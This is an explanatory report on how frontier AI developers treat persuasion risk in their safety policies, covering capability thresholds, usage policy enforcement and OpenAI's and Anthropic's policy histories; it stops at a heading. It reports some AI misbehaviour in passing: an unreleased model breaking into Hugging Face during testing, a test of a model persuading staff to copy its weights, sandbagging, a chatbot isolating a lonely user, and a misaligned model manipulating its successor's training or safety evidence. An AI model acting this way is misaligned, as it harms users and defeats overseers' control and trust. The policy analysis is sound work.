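# Persuasion risk in AI safety policy: capability thresholds or usage policy enforcement

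## How capability thresholds and usage policies work

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules for managing the risks those models may create, but they disagree about how the rules should treat persuasion. The worry is that people will use AI models to change what others believe or do, with a skill or on a scale that causes serious harm. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed persuasion from the list of risks that can hold back a release, and now relies largely on policing how customers use its models after release. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework on 22 September. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first such policy on 19 September 2023 and has never set a threshold for persuasion.

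Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A doctor who talks a patient into giving up cigarettes is persuading. Harmful manipulation is a narrower category that involves bypassing or exploiting people's judgement and causing harm. A caller who poses as the bank's fraud desk and frightens a pensioner into moving her savings is manipulating her. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift public opinion or behaviour, as when a lobbying firm invents two hundred local residents and writes to the newspaper in their names to oppose a new bypass. Each letter might be accurate and politely argued, but its author is invented, so a reader who judged the letters one by one could miss the deception.

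OpenAI and Google DeepMind define harmful manipulation differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company keeps to meet Californian and European law, uses the term for the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the model and defines the risk as people misusing one with high manipulative capabilities in ways that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm.

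### A capability threshold, from threat model to release

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have specified safeguards in place before releasing the model or developing it further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set similar thresholds, defining the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that point. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already written detailed policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes what the three had in common. All of them had a threshold for biological weapons, which is the easiest case to follow because the harm is an attack with countable victims and experts know the steps that lead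 to it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the work starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how they would do it, and what the AI model would contribute. OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons includes a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known agent but lacks the expertise. Google DeepMind reasoned in its 2024 framework, which METR quotes, that many dangerous agents are out of amateurs' reach because amateurs do not know which ones to seek or how to get them, and that a language model could supply that knowledge. OpenAI fears that attacks by non-state groups would become more frequent as a result. It reserves the procedure for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI calls a risk area that has thresholds a Tracked Category,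 and an area must meet five criteria to become one.

OpenAI derives two thresholds from the threat model. A model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much a model adds to an actor's ability to cause harm. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is also based on uplift, but for actors with low to medium resources and compared with what they could do without generative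 AI.

The next step is a pre-deployment evaluation, a test of the model before release. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), with questions on tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. They also test whether the model can use outside tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals, and they give it the best supporting software they have. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It first runs automated tests with preset pass marks, and can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts.

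OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, two of its 2024 models, illustrate how thresholds are applied. According to METR, OpenAI compared the models' answers to long biology questions with those of experts, assessed how useful the models were to experts, and measured how far they could automate laboratory work. It concluded that the models could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. OpenAI therefore rated them "medium" on the scale then in force, which still allowed their release. Its 2025 framework has no "medium" level.

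The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel does not decide on test scores alone, since it also considers how sound the tests were. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Google DeepMind builds in a margin differently, by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between assessments.

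Once a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it and must describe them in a Safeguards Report. In the report, the company lists the ways the harm could still occur, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguard works, and assesses the remaining risk. For biological weapons, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for them, and limit the most capable version to people whose identity it has checked. OpenAI must also protect the model from theft.

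The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, with any redactions it considers necessary.

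At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place earlier, while it is still developing the model, and must halt development until it has specified them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

All of this depends on the company's estimate of what its model can do, which can be wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated the model's abilities. The steps above come from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting.

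Anthropic began with much the same design. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to required protections, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds, or if they had passed one and Anthropic had already installed the stricter safeguards and done a follow-up assessment. Anthropic revised the policy substantially on 24 February 2026. The main chapters of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review.

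### Usage policy enforcement, from rule to public report

A usage policy is a developer's rules for what customers may do with its models, and enforcement means detecting and stopping breaches after release. For example, a political consultancy might open a dozen accounts and have a model write thousands of online comments attacking a mayoral candidate in the voices of made-up voters.

OpenAI prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The consultancy therefore breaches this policy with its first comment, whether or not the comment is true, well written or seen by anyone. Nobody has to establish how persuasive the model is to show that the policy was broken.

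Enforcing a usage policy depends on detecting violations. OpenAI's channels for detecting safety incidents include automated monitoring, employee concerns, user complaints, tips from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. To catch persuasion misuse, automated monitoring has to look beyond single messages. One request for a comment in the voice of a retired nurse worried about the local hospital looks innocent, but four hundred such requests from linked accounts, each with a new name and the same target, look suspicious.

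At OpenAI, the people who enforce usage policies are different from those who run the threshold process. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) assigned this work to its platform safety teams, which write the usage policies, monitor deployed models, act against breaches and report what they learn to the upstream safety teams. In the consultancy's case, investigators would try to link the accounts, identify who was behind them, and determine how much material they had produced and where it had gone.

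OpenAI can then ban single users or whole organisations, permanently if necessary, and identity checks make it harder for them to return under new names. But a ban only ends the consultancy's access to OpenAI's models. Comments already posted on social networks stay up unless the networks remove them, and the consultancy can try another developer's model the same day.

OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse it has disrupted, including influence operations, and reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. The public reports cover only the campaigns that OpenAI found and chose to describe, so readers cannot tell from them how many it missed.

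| | Capability threshold | Usage policy enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Tests and expert judgement that a model has reached a level fixed in advance | Signs that a customer has broken a rule |
| When | Before release; at OpenAI's Critical level, during development | After release, once misuse has begun |
| On whom it acts | The developer, which must hold the model back until the safeguards suffice | The customer, who loses access |
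| Who decides | At OpenAI, the chief executive, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; at Google DeepMind, an internal governance body | At OpenAI, the platform safety teams |
| What outsiders can check | The wording of the threshold, and the test results and reasons for release that the company publishes | The wording of the policy, and the cases that the company publishes |

### Shared tools, different obligations

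Capability thresholds and usage policies rely on the same tools. OpenAI's list of safeguards that could make a High-capability model safe to release includes monitoring of requests and overall patterns of use, human investigation, bans and identity checks. Google DeepMind's list for models that reach a CCL is similar and includes account moderation and user verification. The software that flags someone asking about pathogens may work in much the same way as the software that flags the fake voters, and both lead to the same kind of ban.

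A threshold adds an obligation to show, before release, that the safeguards are sufficient. If persuasion were still a Tracked Category and a new model had reached High, OpenAI would have to satisfy its Safety Advisory Group that its defences against campaigns like the consultancy's were good enough. If it relied on monitoring, it could have testers attack the monitoring and count what got through, check how quickly its staff had responded in the past, or see how many accounts a tester could open undetected. Google DeepMind would need a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess, to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI may well run the same checks on its monitoring for influence operations today, but its Preparedness Framework does not make a release depend on them.

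The obligation is weaker than it sounds, because the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. OpenAI uses outside testers only when it decides a release warrants them and they are available. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind can consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker protections, reasoning that its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

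Enforcement has the advantage of responding to what people do, without needing a forecast. OpenAI can shut down a campaign with a few hundred readers even though it falls far below the company's bar for severe harm. OpenAI holds that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release.

### Rules for the model itself

A third instrument is model behaviour rules, the developer's written rules for how the model should act. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would from then on handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

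These rules act on the model, mainly through training, whereas a usage policy acts on the user. If the consultancy asks outright for two hundred fake voters, a well-trained model declines and there is nothing to investigate. If it asks for one plausible comment at a time, the model has little evidence of a campaign, and only someone who can look across accounts can detect it. A usage policy also doesn't help when the model itself manipulates the user. For example, a chatbot might flatter a lonely user until she stops seeing her friends. No customer has misused anything, so there is nobody to ban.

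OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. The company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Until they do, the Model Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models, but testing and monitoring are still needed to find out how they treat users.

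## OpenAI's case for taking persuasion out of its thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, and for the next sixteen months a high enough rating for persuasion could hold back a release. The framework covered four areas of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy (a model's ability to act and gather resources by itself), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each area had four levels, from low to critical.

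### The 2023 persuasion levels

OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion it could make easy to produce. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a canvasser's long conversation on a doorstep. A model that matches the canvasser can have that conversation with a million people with almost no human effort. Each higher level therefore compares the model's output with a more powerful form of human persuasion.

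| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level | What the level triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as "reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are already everywhere and have little effect | Nothing: OpenAI could release the model |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a random person | Campaigns, marketers and scammers would gain the equivalent of a big, cheap workforce of moderate skill | OpenAI could still release the model |
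| High | Content with "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | The model could have a dramatic effect on elections | No release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and stronger security against theft |
| Critical | Content that can "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against "their natural interest" | Whoever held the model could use it to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy | No further development until safeguards brought the risk down to high |

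OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent". The leader of a mass movement might qualify, but it is hard to see how a tester would show that a model is as persuasive as such a leader. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels in all four areas were speculative and said it expected to refine them.

OpenAI planned to score each model twice, before and after adding safeguards, and it used persuasion to illustrate the procedure. In the example, the team that runs the tests rates a newly trained model's persuasion risk as high. OpenAI holds back the release and secures the model against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes safeguards, the leadership approves them, and repeated tests put the remaining risk at medium. An outside auditor then checks the result, if a qualified one is available, and OpenAI releases the model.

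Besides politics, OpenAI put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in the persuasion category. OpenAI's sample scorecard, which contained no real results, included a test of whether employees would enter their passwords on a fake site after reading an email written by the model. Another tested whether the model could talk staff into copying its weights (the files that make up the model) to a new location. The scorecard also had an entry for the share of users using the model for political persuasion, so OpenAI intended to use evidence from after release as well as test results.

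### The deep research rating and the API

OpenAI's staff ran tests that indicated one of the four levels for a model, and the Safety Advisory Group then decided the level. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025) reports one of the last persuasion ratings before the change. Deep research is an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes long reports. The group rated it medium in all four areas.

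OpenAI ran three persuasion tests. The first used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Human evaluators, who were not the original posters, scored replies from models and people on a scale of 1 to 5. All the models tested, including deep research, beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the second test, deep research played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which played someone who had just received $100. It got a payment in 36 per cent of conversations. In the third, deep research had to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. It succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for o3-mini, a smaller model.

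OpenAI did not think that deep research would be much use for mass persuasion, despite its "impressive structured arguments". The model was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, so a propagandist would probably choose something cheaper, faster and less wordy. OpenAI added that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the real risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. The influence operations it had found on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

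A press report at the time claimed that OpenAI was keeping deep research out of its API, the interface through which developers build a model into their own software, because of concerns about persuasion. The concern would make sense, since an API makes it easier to automate a campaign, but the reported motive remains unconfirmed. OpenAI mentions no such decision in the card's persuasion section. A medium rating allowed release under the rules of the time, so if OpenAI did hold the model back over persuasion, it went beyond what its framework required. It later opened the API to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*.

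### What changed in April 2025

Seven weeks after publishing the deep research card, OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework. The new version has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, meaning at least thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work dealt with many lesser harms.

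The five criteria for a Tracked Category, which OpenAI based partly on a framework by Meta, are as follows:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that would produce severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, with the same actors or at the same cost.
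- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or there is no feasible way to prevent the harm from following.

OpenAI gave persuasion a single paragraph, most of which describes how the company addresses persuasion outside the framework. OpenAI ends the paragraph by stating that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It does not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

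Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI itself made the narrower claim that persuasion was still a risk but belonged outside this framework.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the following is an inference from the wording of the criteria and OpenAI's earlier writing.

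Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion. In 2023 OpenAI described how persuasive models could be used to swing elections and control states, though it didn't trace a path from there to deaths or financial losses. Such paths are easy to find. During an epidemic, a campaign against a vaccine could lead thousands of people to refuse it and die. A convincing false rumour about a large bank could start a run on it that spreads to other banks. These examples may be unlikely, but the criterion only requires an identifiable path.

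Judging by OpenAI's own explanation, the question is whether the harm from persuasion is severe. Under the 2025 definition, a manipulated election is severe harm only if it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. The same was largely true in 2023, when OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Yet it justified the high level for persuasion by the effect on elections, which is neither a casualty nor a financial loss. The 2023 framework therefore included a category whose main harm did not obviously meet the framework's own definition. OpenAI could have removed persuasion to fix this inconsistency while still believing it was just as dangerous. Some critics would instead have changed the definition to cover slow and spread-out harm.

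Persuasion does worst on the measurable criterion, which requires tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. OpenAI had tests, but it acknowledged in the deep research card that they left out personalisation, distribution and repetition. The ChangeMyView test measured how convincing evaluators found a single written reply. In the other two tests the target was an AI model, and the results may not carry over to people. None of the three tests measured how many voters a six-month campaign would win over.

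Whether persuasion is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Governments ran covert influence campaigns with paid staff long before 2021, so a state that uses AI to spread propaganda abroad is not doing something new. But OpenAI's wording also covers scale, cost and the type of actor. If one person with a laptop could run a campaign that used to take an office full of writers, the campaign would be new in at least two of these respects. Cheap persuasion was also what OpenAI was worried about in 2023. There is little doubt that persuasion at the 2023 framework's critical level would be net new, because no existing tool can convince nearly everyone to act against their own interests.

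The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion counts against including persuasion in one respect, because most persuasion works slowly and opponents can expose and answer a campaign while it is running. However, a risk only has to be one or the other. A bank run can do its damage within days, and a country can rarely repeat an election once the winner has taken office. The answer again depends on the threat model, and OpenAI has not published one for persuasion.

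On this reading, persuasion fails the measurement criterion and may fail the severity criterion, and failing either would be enough to exclude it. But OpenAI was more flexible with AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that risk by calling it plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, although it also described the acceleration as hard to track and its consequences as hard to predict. OpenAI therefore gave reasons for tracking self-improvement that readers can dispute, but it gave no similar account for persuasion.

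### Why persuasion is not a Research Category either

The 2025 framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It covers five areas: nuclear and radiological capabilities, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction).

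OpenAI included nuclear weapons because it could not fully study them without access to classified information, and because a would-be builder would still face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. It included long-range autonomy because it considered its threat models too immature for a Tracked Category but worth more research.

If OpenAI had made persuasion a Research Category, it would have committed to developing threat models for persuasion, improving the tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It would also have had to review the latest research periodically and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which would decide whether the evidence justified changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. This status alone would not have delayed a release. The main benefit would have been a regular chance to reconsider the decision.

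The omission helps to show which criterion OpenAI had in mind. If the only problem were that nobody could measure persuasion well enough, it would fit naturally among the Research Categories, which OpenAI created partly for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. But a Research Category must also have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, so leaving persuasion off both lists makes sense if OpenAI believed that it lacked even that potential. That is a much stronger claim than that the tests were poor, and OpenAI has offered little public argument for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to this omission in particular in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

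Parts of the old category survived. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and its definition of undermining safeguards includes deception. A model that tricks an employee into revealing a password can therefore still come under the framework if it does so during a cyberattack. Mass political persuasion and a chatbot's slow influence on its user have no obvious place on either list.

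### What OpenAI relies on instead

Instead of thresholds, OpenAI pointed to the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its misuse investigations. The Model Spec prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views, and the company builds safeguards to support that rule. OpenAI also continues to study how persuasive its models are and how people relate to them, including the effects on users' emotional well-being.

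Many of these measures were already in use. In the deep research card, where persuasion was still a tracked risk, OpenAI listed a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion tasks, monitoring for persuasion risks, and targeted investigations of influence operations and improper political activity. In April 2025 it kept this general approach but removed the requirement to show before release that the persuasion risk was acceptable. When it made the change, OpenAI offered no measure of how much the investigations catch.

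OpenAI also supports content provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how people have altered it. The company sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a technical standard for attaching these records to digital files. It also worked with lawmakers and other companies to support bills on AI content provenance in Florida and California. Provenance is most useful for images, audio and video. A comment copied from a chatbot into a web form generally carries no such record.

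OpenAI argues more broadly that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not develop the point at length, but there are plausible reasons for it. A developer can ban a customer, but it doesn't control the social networks or rival models that the customer can still use. Even a good provenance standard achieves little if platforms strip the records or readers ignore them. If OpenAI held back a model for being too persuasive, a campaign could use a slightly weaker one and lose very little.

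This argument supports adding measures outside the company, but it does not by itself justify reducing the company's internal ones. Defence against biological weapons also needs public measures, and OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework by promising to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology. It still keeps a biology threshold for its models. To justify treating persuasion differently, OpenAI needs a reason why a threshold in particular would work badly for persuasion.

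### The argument at its strongest

The best reason for taking persuasion out of the thresholds is that a threshold is useful only where a measurable ability marks a sharp increase in danger. OpenAI has not set out this argument in full, but it is consistent with the 2025 criteria and the company's experience with deep research.

Biological weapons are close to the ideal case for a capability threshold. A novice who lacks one essential step cannot make the weapon, and testers can check whether a model supplies that step.

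Persuasion has no obvious missing step. Roughly, the number of minds a campaign changes is the number of people it reaches times the share it convinces. A dull campaign that reaches ten million people and convinces one in a thousand changes ten thousand minds. A campaign that is ten times as convincing but reaches only ten thousand people changes a hundred. Testing a model's writing helps estimate how convincing a campaign would be, but the bigger difference in this example comes from reach, which depends on money, accounts and platforms.

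OpenAI expected propagandists to pass over deep research, despite its well-structured arguments, and use a cheaper model. A threshold based on the quality of argument could therefore restrict deep research while allowing the model that propagandists prefer. OpenAI would also have trouble deciding where to set the threshold. If it chose the 2023 medium level, the threshold would catch models that already write as persuasively as ordinary people, and it would no longer separate one new model from the next. If it chose the high level, it would have to measure whether a model matched a "country-wide change agent".

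A badly placed threshold could also lead the developer to restrict a great deal of legitimate writing, because the ability that helps a propagandist also helps a charity raise money or a doctor explain why a patient should take a medicine. A model that stayed below the threshold could give the developer false confidence. On this view, the developer would do better to put its effort into finding campaigns, because a campaign leaves evidence of who is behind it and what they are trying to do.

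This is a good argument against the high level that OpenAI wrote in 2023, but it has two weaknesses.

OpenAI accepts thresholds based on scale in other areas. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and OpenAI counts a greater volume of existing kinds of attack as part of the danger. It also defines High in general as a significant increase in existing risks and reserves qualitatively new threats for Critical, so a model can reach High without creating a new kind of danger. OpenAI also kept cybersecurity in its thresholds even though its tests were imperfect. In the deep research card, it acknowledged that its hacking exercises did not represent real operations, and it planned harder exercises and a simulated network to run them in. A defender of the persuasion decision can reply, probably correctly, that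 a simulated network behaves much more like a real network than a simulated electorate behaves like a real one, but this is an argument about how hard the tests are to build.

The other weakness concerns the critical level from 2023. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could be dangerous in a single conversation with an official who holds a state secret, or with an engineer who can switch off a power station. At this level, greater ability does make a model much more dangerous, even though testing for it on real people would raise serious ethical problems. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept this one as a warning threshold for a capability that no model had yet shown. It has not explained publicly why it removed all four.

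### OpenAI's framework since April 2025

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds in August 2026. When it assessed whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it used the 2025 definition, which refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2023 version referred to all software projects.

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency in its safety work to the break-in at Hugging Face that July and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The measures announced with the rewrite also concern how OpenAI trains and contains its models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned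 training run on hold. According to Constantin, OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computing power. These reasons for the rewrite have little to do with persuasion, so they give no reason to expect OpenAI to bring the category back, although they do not rule it out.

OpenAI does cover manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it keeps to meet legal requirements. That document sets out risk tiers for four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Persuasion is still not a Tracked Category under the Preparedness Framework, which has its own list and thresholds. But OpenAI now includes influence operations and election interference in a formal risk framework, about a year after it removed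 persuasion from the one it wrote voluntarily.

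## Anthropic's case for waiting

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, but it gave a different reason. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but said it did not think the capability was understood well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic then deleted the footnote without saying why.

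| Version of the policy | Persuasion | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No entry; Anthropic leaves misinformation to its other safety work | An example of dangerous misuse, with tests to follow |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A footnote | A named entry, with a promise to assess the risk |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same footnote | The same entry |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No entry or footnote | No entry |
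| 3.4, July 2026 | No entry or footnote | No entry |

### Out of scope in 2023

The first version of the policy covered only catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it considered important but outside the policy's scope.

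Anthropic's definition is close to the standard of severe harm that OpenAI adopted in 2025. Persuasion usually causes harm indirectly, because somebody has to read the message, believe it and act on it. Even a well-understood risk of election manipulation would probably have fallen outside Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's first framework, which followed three months later, did cover persuasion, so the two companies began with opposite policies.

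### The footnote of October 2024

The footnote first appeared in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic (2026) lists no version between 1.0 and 2.0 in its public history of the policy. In the footnote, Anthropic recognised "the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models" but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It said it was consulting experts and linked to its own 2024 study of how persuasive its models were.

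The footnote was a small step towards covering persuasion. In 2023 Anthropic had excluded indirect social harm from the policy altogether, but the words "not yet" and "current" in the footnote suggest that the policy might include persuasion later.

Anthropic had a good reason to be careful about adding thresholds, although it did not cite that reason in connection with persuasion. In 2023 it had set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In the same revision that introduced the footnote, it downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would not automatically take effect. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat,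 and that it no longer thought the level it had picked justified stricter safeguards. A persuasion threshold written in 2024 could easily have gone the same way. OpenAI had a persuasion threshold and removed it six months after Anthropic's revision.

### What cyber operations got

Versions 2.0 and 2.2 also listed capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but for which Anthropic did not yet know the right threshold. The only one listed was cyber operations. Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, for example by discovering unknown software flaws or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

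The entry committed Anthropic to asking cyber experts how its models might help both attackers and defenders, and to considering releasing advanced models in stages or only to some users. Anthropic would also test models for these abilities, before or after release, and document notable results alongside its main capability reports. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. The goal was to work out what the threshold and safeguards should be in a later version of the policy.

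These commitments were modest, and none required Anthropic to hold back a release. But after a year, an outsider could check whether Anthropic had tested its models and published anything. The persuasion footnote gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Anthropic said it was consulting experts, but not which ones, what it was asking them or when it would report back.

Anthropic put cyber operations on the list because it did not know where to set the threshold, but it left persuasion off because it did not understand the capability well enough. Similar uncertainty led to a research commitment for cyber operations but not for persuasion.

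One explanation is that Anthropic knew much less about persuasion than about hacking. It could describe the hacking skills that worried it and the attacks they would make possible, and mainly lacked a threshold for acting. With persuasion, it may not have known which skill to measure. A model that writes a convincing essay may be bad at befriending someone over six months, and neither skill is the same as tailoring a message to each of a million voters. This could justify leaving persuasion out of the thresholds, but it is a weak reason for leaving it off Anthropic's list of capabilities that "require significant investigation".

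### The footnote disappears

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.0 omits both the footnote and the cyber entry. GovAI noted that Anthropic had removed cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but does not mention persuasion. Since Anthropic removed several other risks at the same time, it most likely dropped the footnote because it was narrowing the whole policy, not because it had learned something new about persuasion.

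In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) does not discuss persuasion either, but some of its reasons for the change apply to it. Anthropic had found thresholds much more ambiguous in practice than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Tests of persuasion would probably be even less conclusive, because the outcome depends on what large numbers of people come to believe.

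Anthropic has updated the policy four times since then. According to its changelog, the updates deal with the thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons, and how the company writes, shares and reviews its risk reports. Version 3.4 has one threshold for automated research, one for misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and two for chemical and biological weapons.

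Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. In the introduction to version 3.4, it says that it also considers other risks important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns". It deals with legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of catastrophic risk. The term now covers the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition no longer specifies a number of deaths or requires that the model cause the damage directly. A propaganda campaign that left several large democracies unable to govern might therefore qualify, although it would probably have been out of scope in 2023. If so, persuasion is missing because Anthropic prioritizes other risks,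 not because the definition excludes it.

Version 3.4 mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. Anthropic worries, for example, that a model working inside an AI company could manipulate how its successor is trained, or the evidence about whether that successor is safe. It recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the "propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic expects to meet the standard behind this recommendation but does not guarantee it. A model that decided by itself to talk an engineer out of running a safety test would clearly be relevant to this threshold, but the same model writing propaganda on a government's orders would not, however persuasive the propaganda was.

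### What the Risk Reports cover

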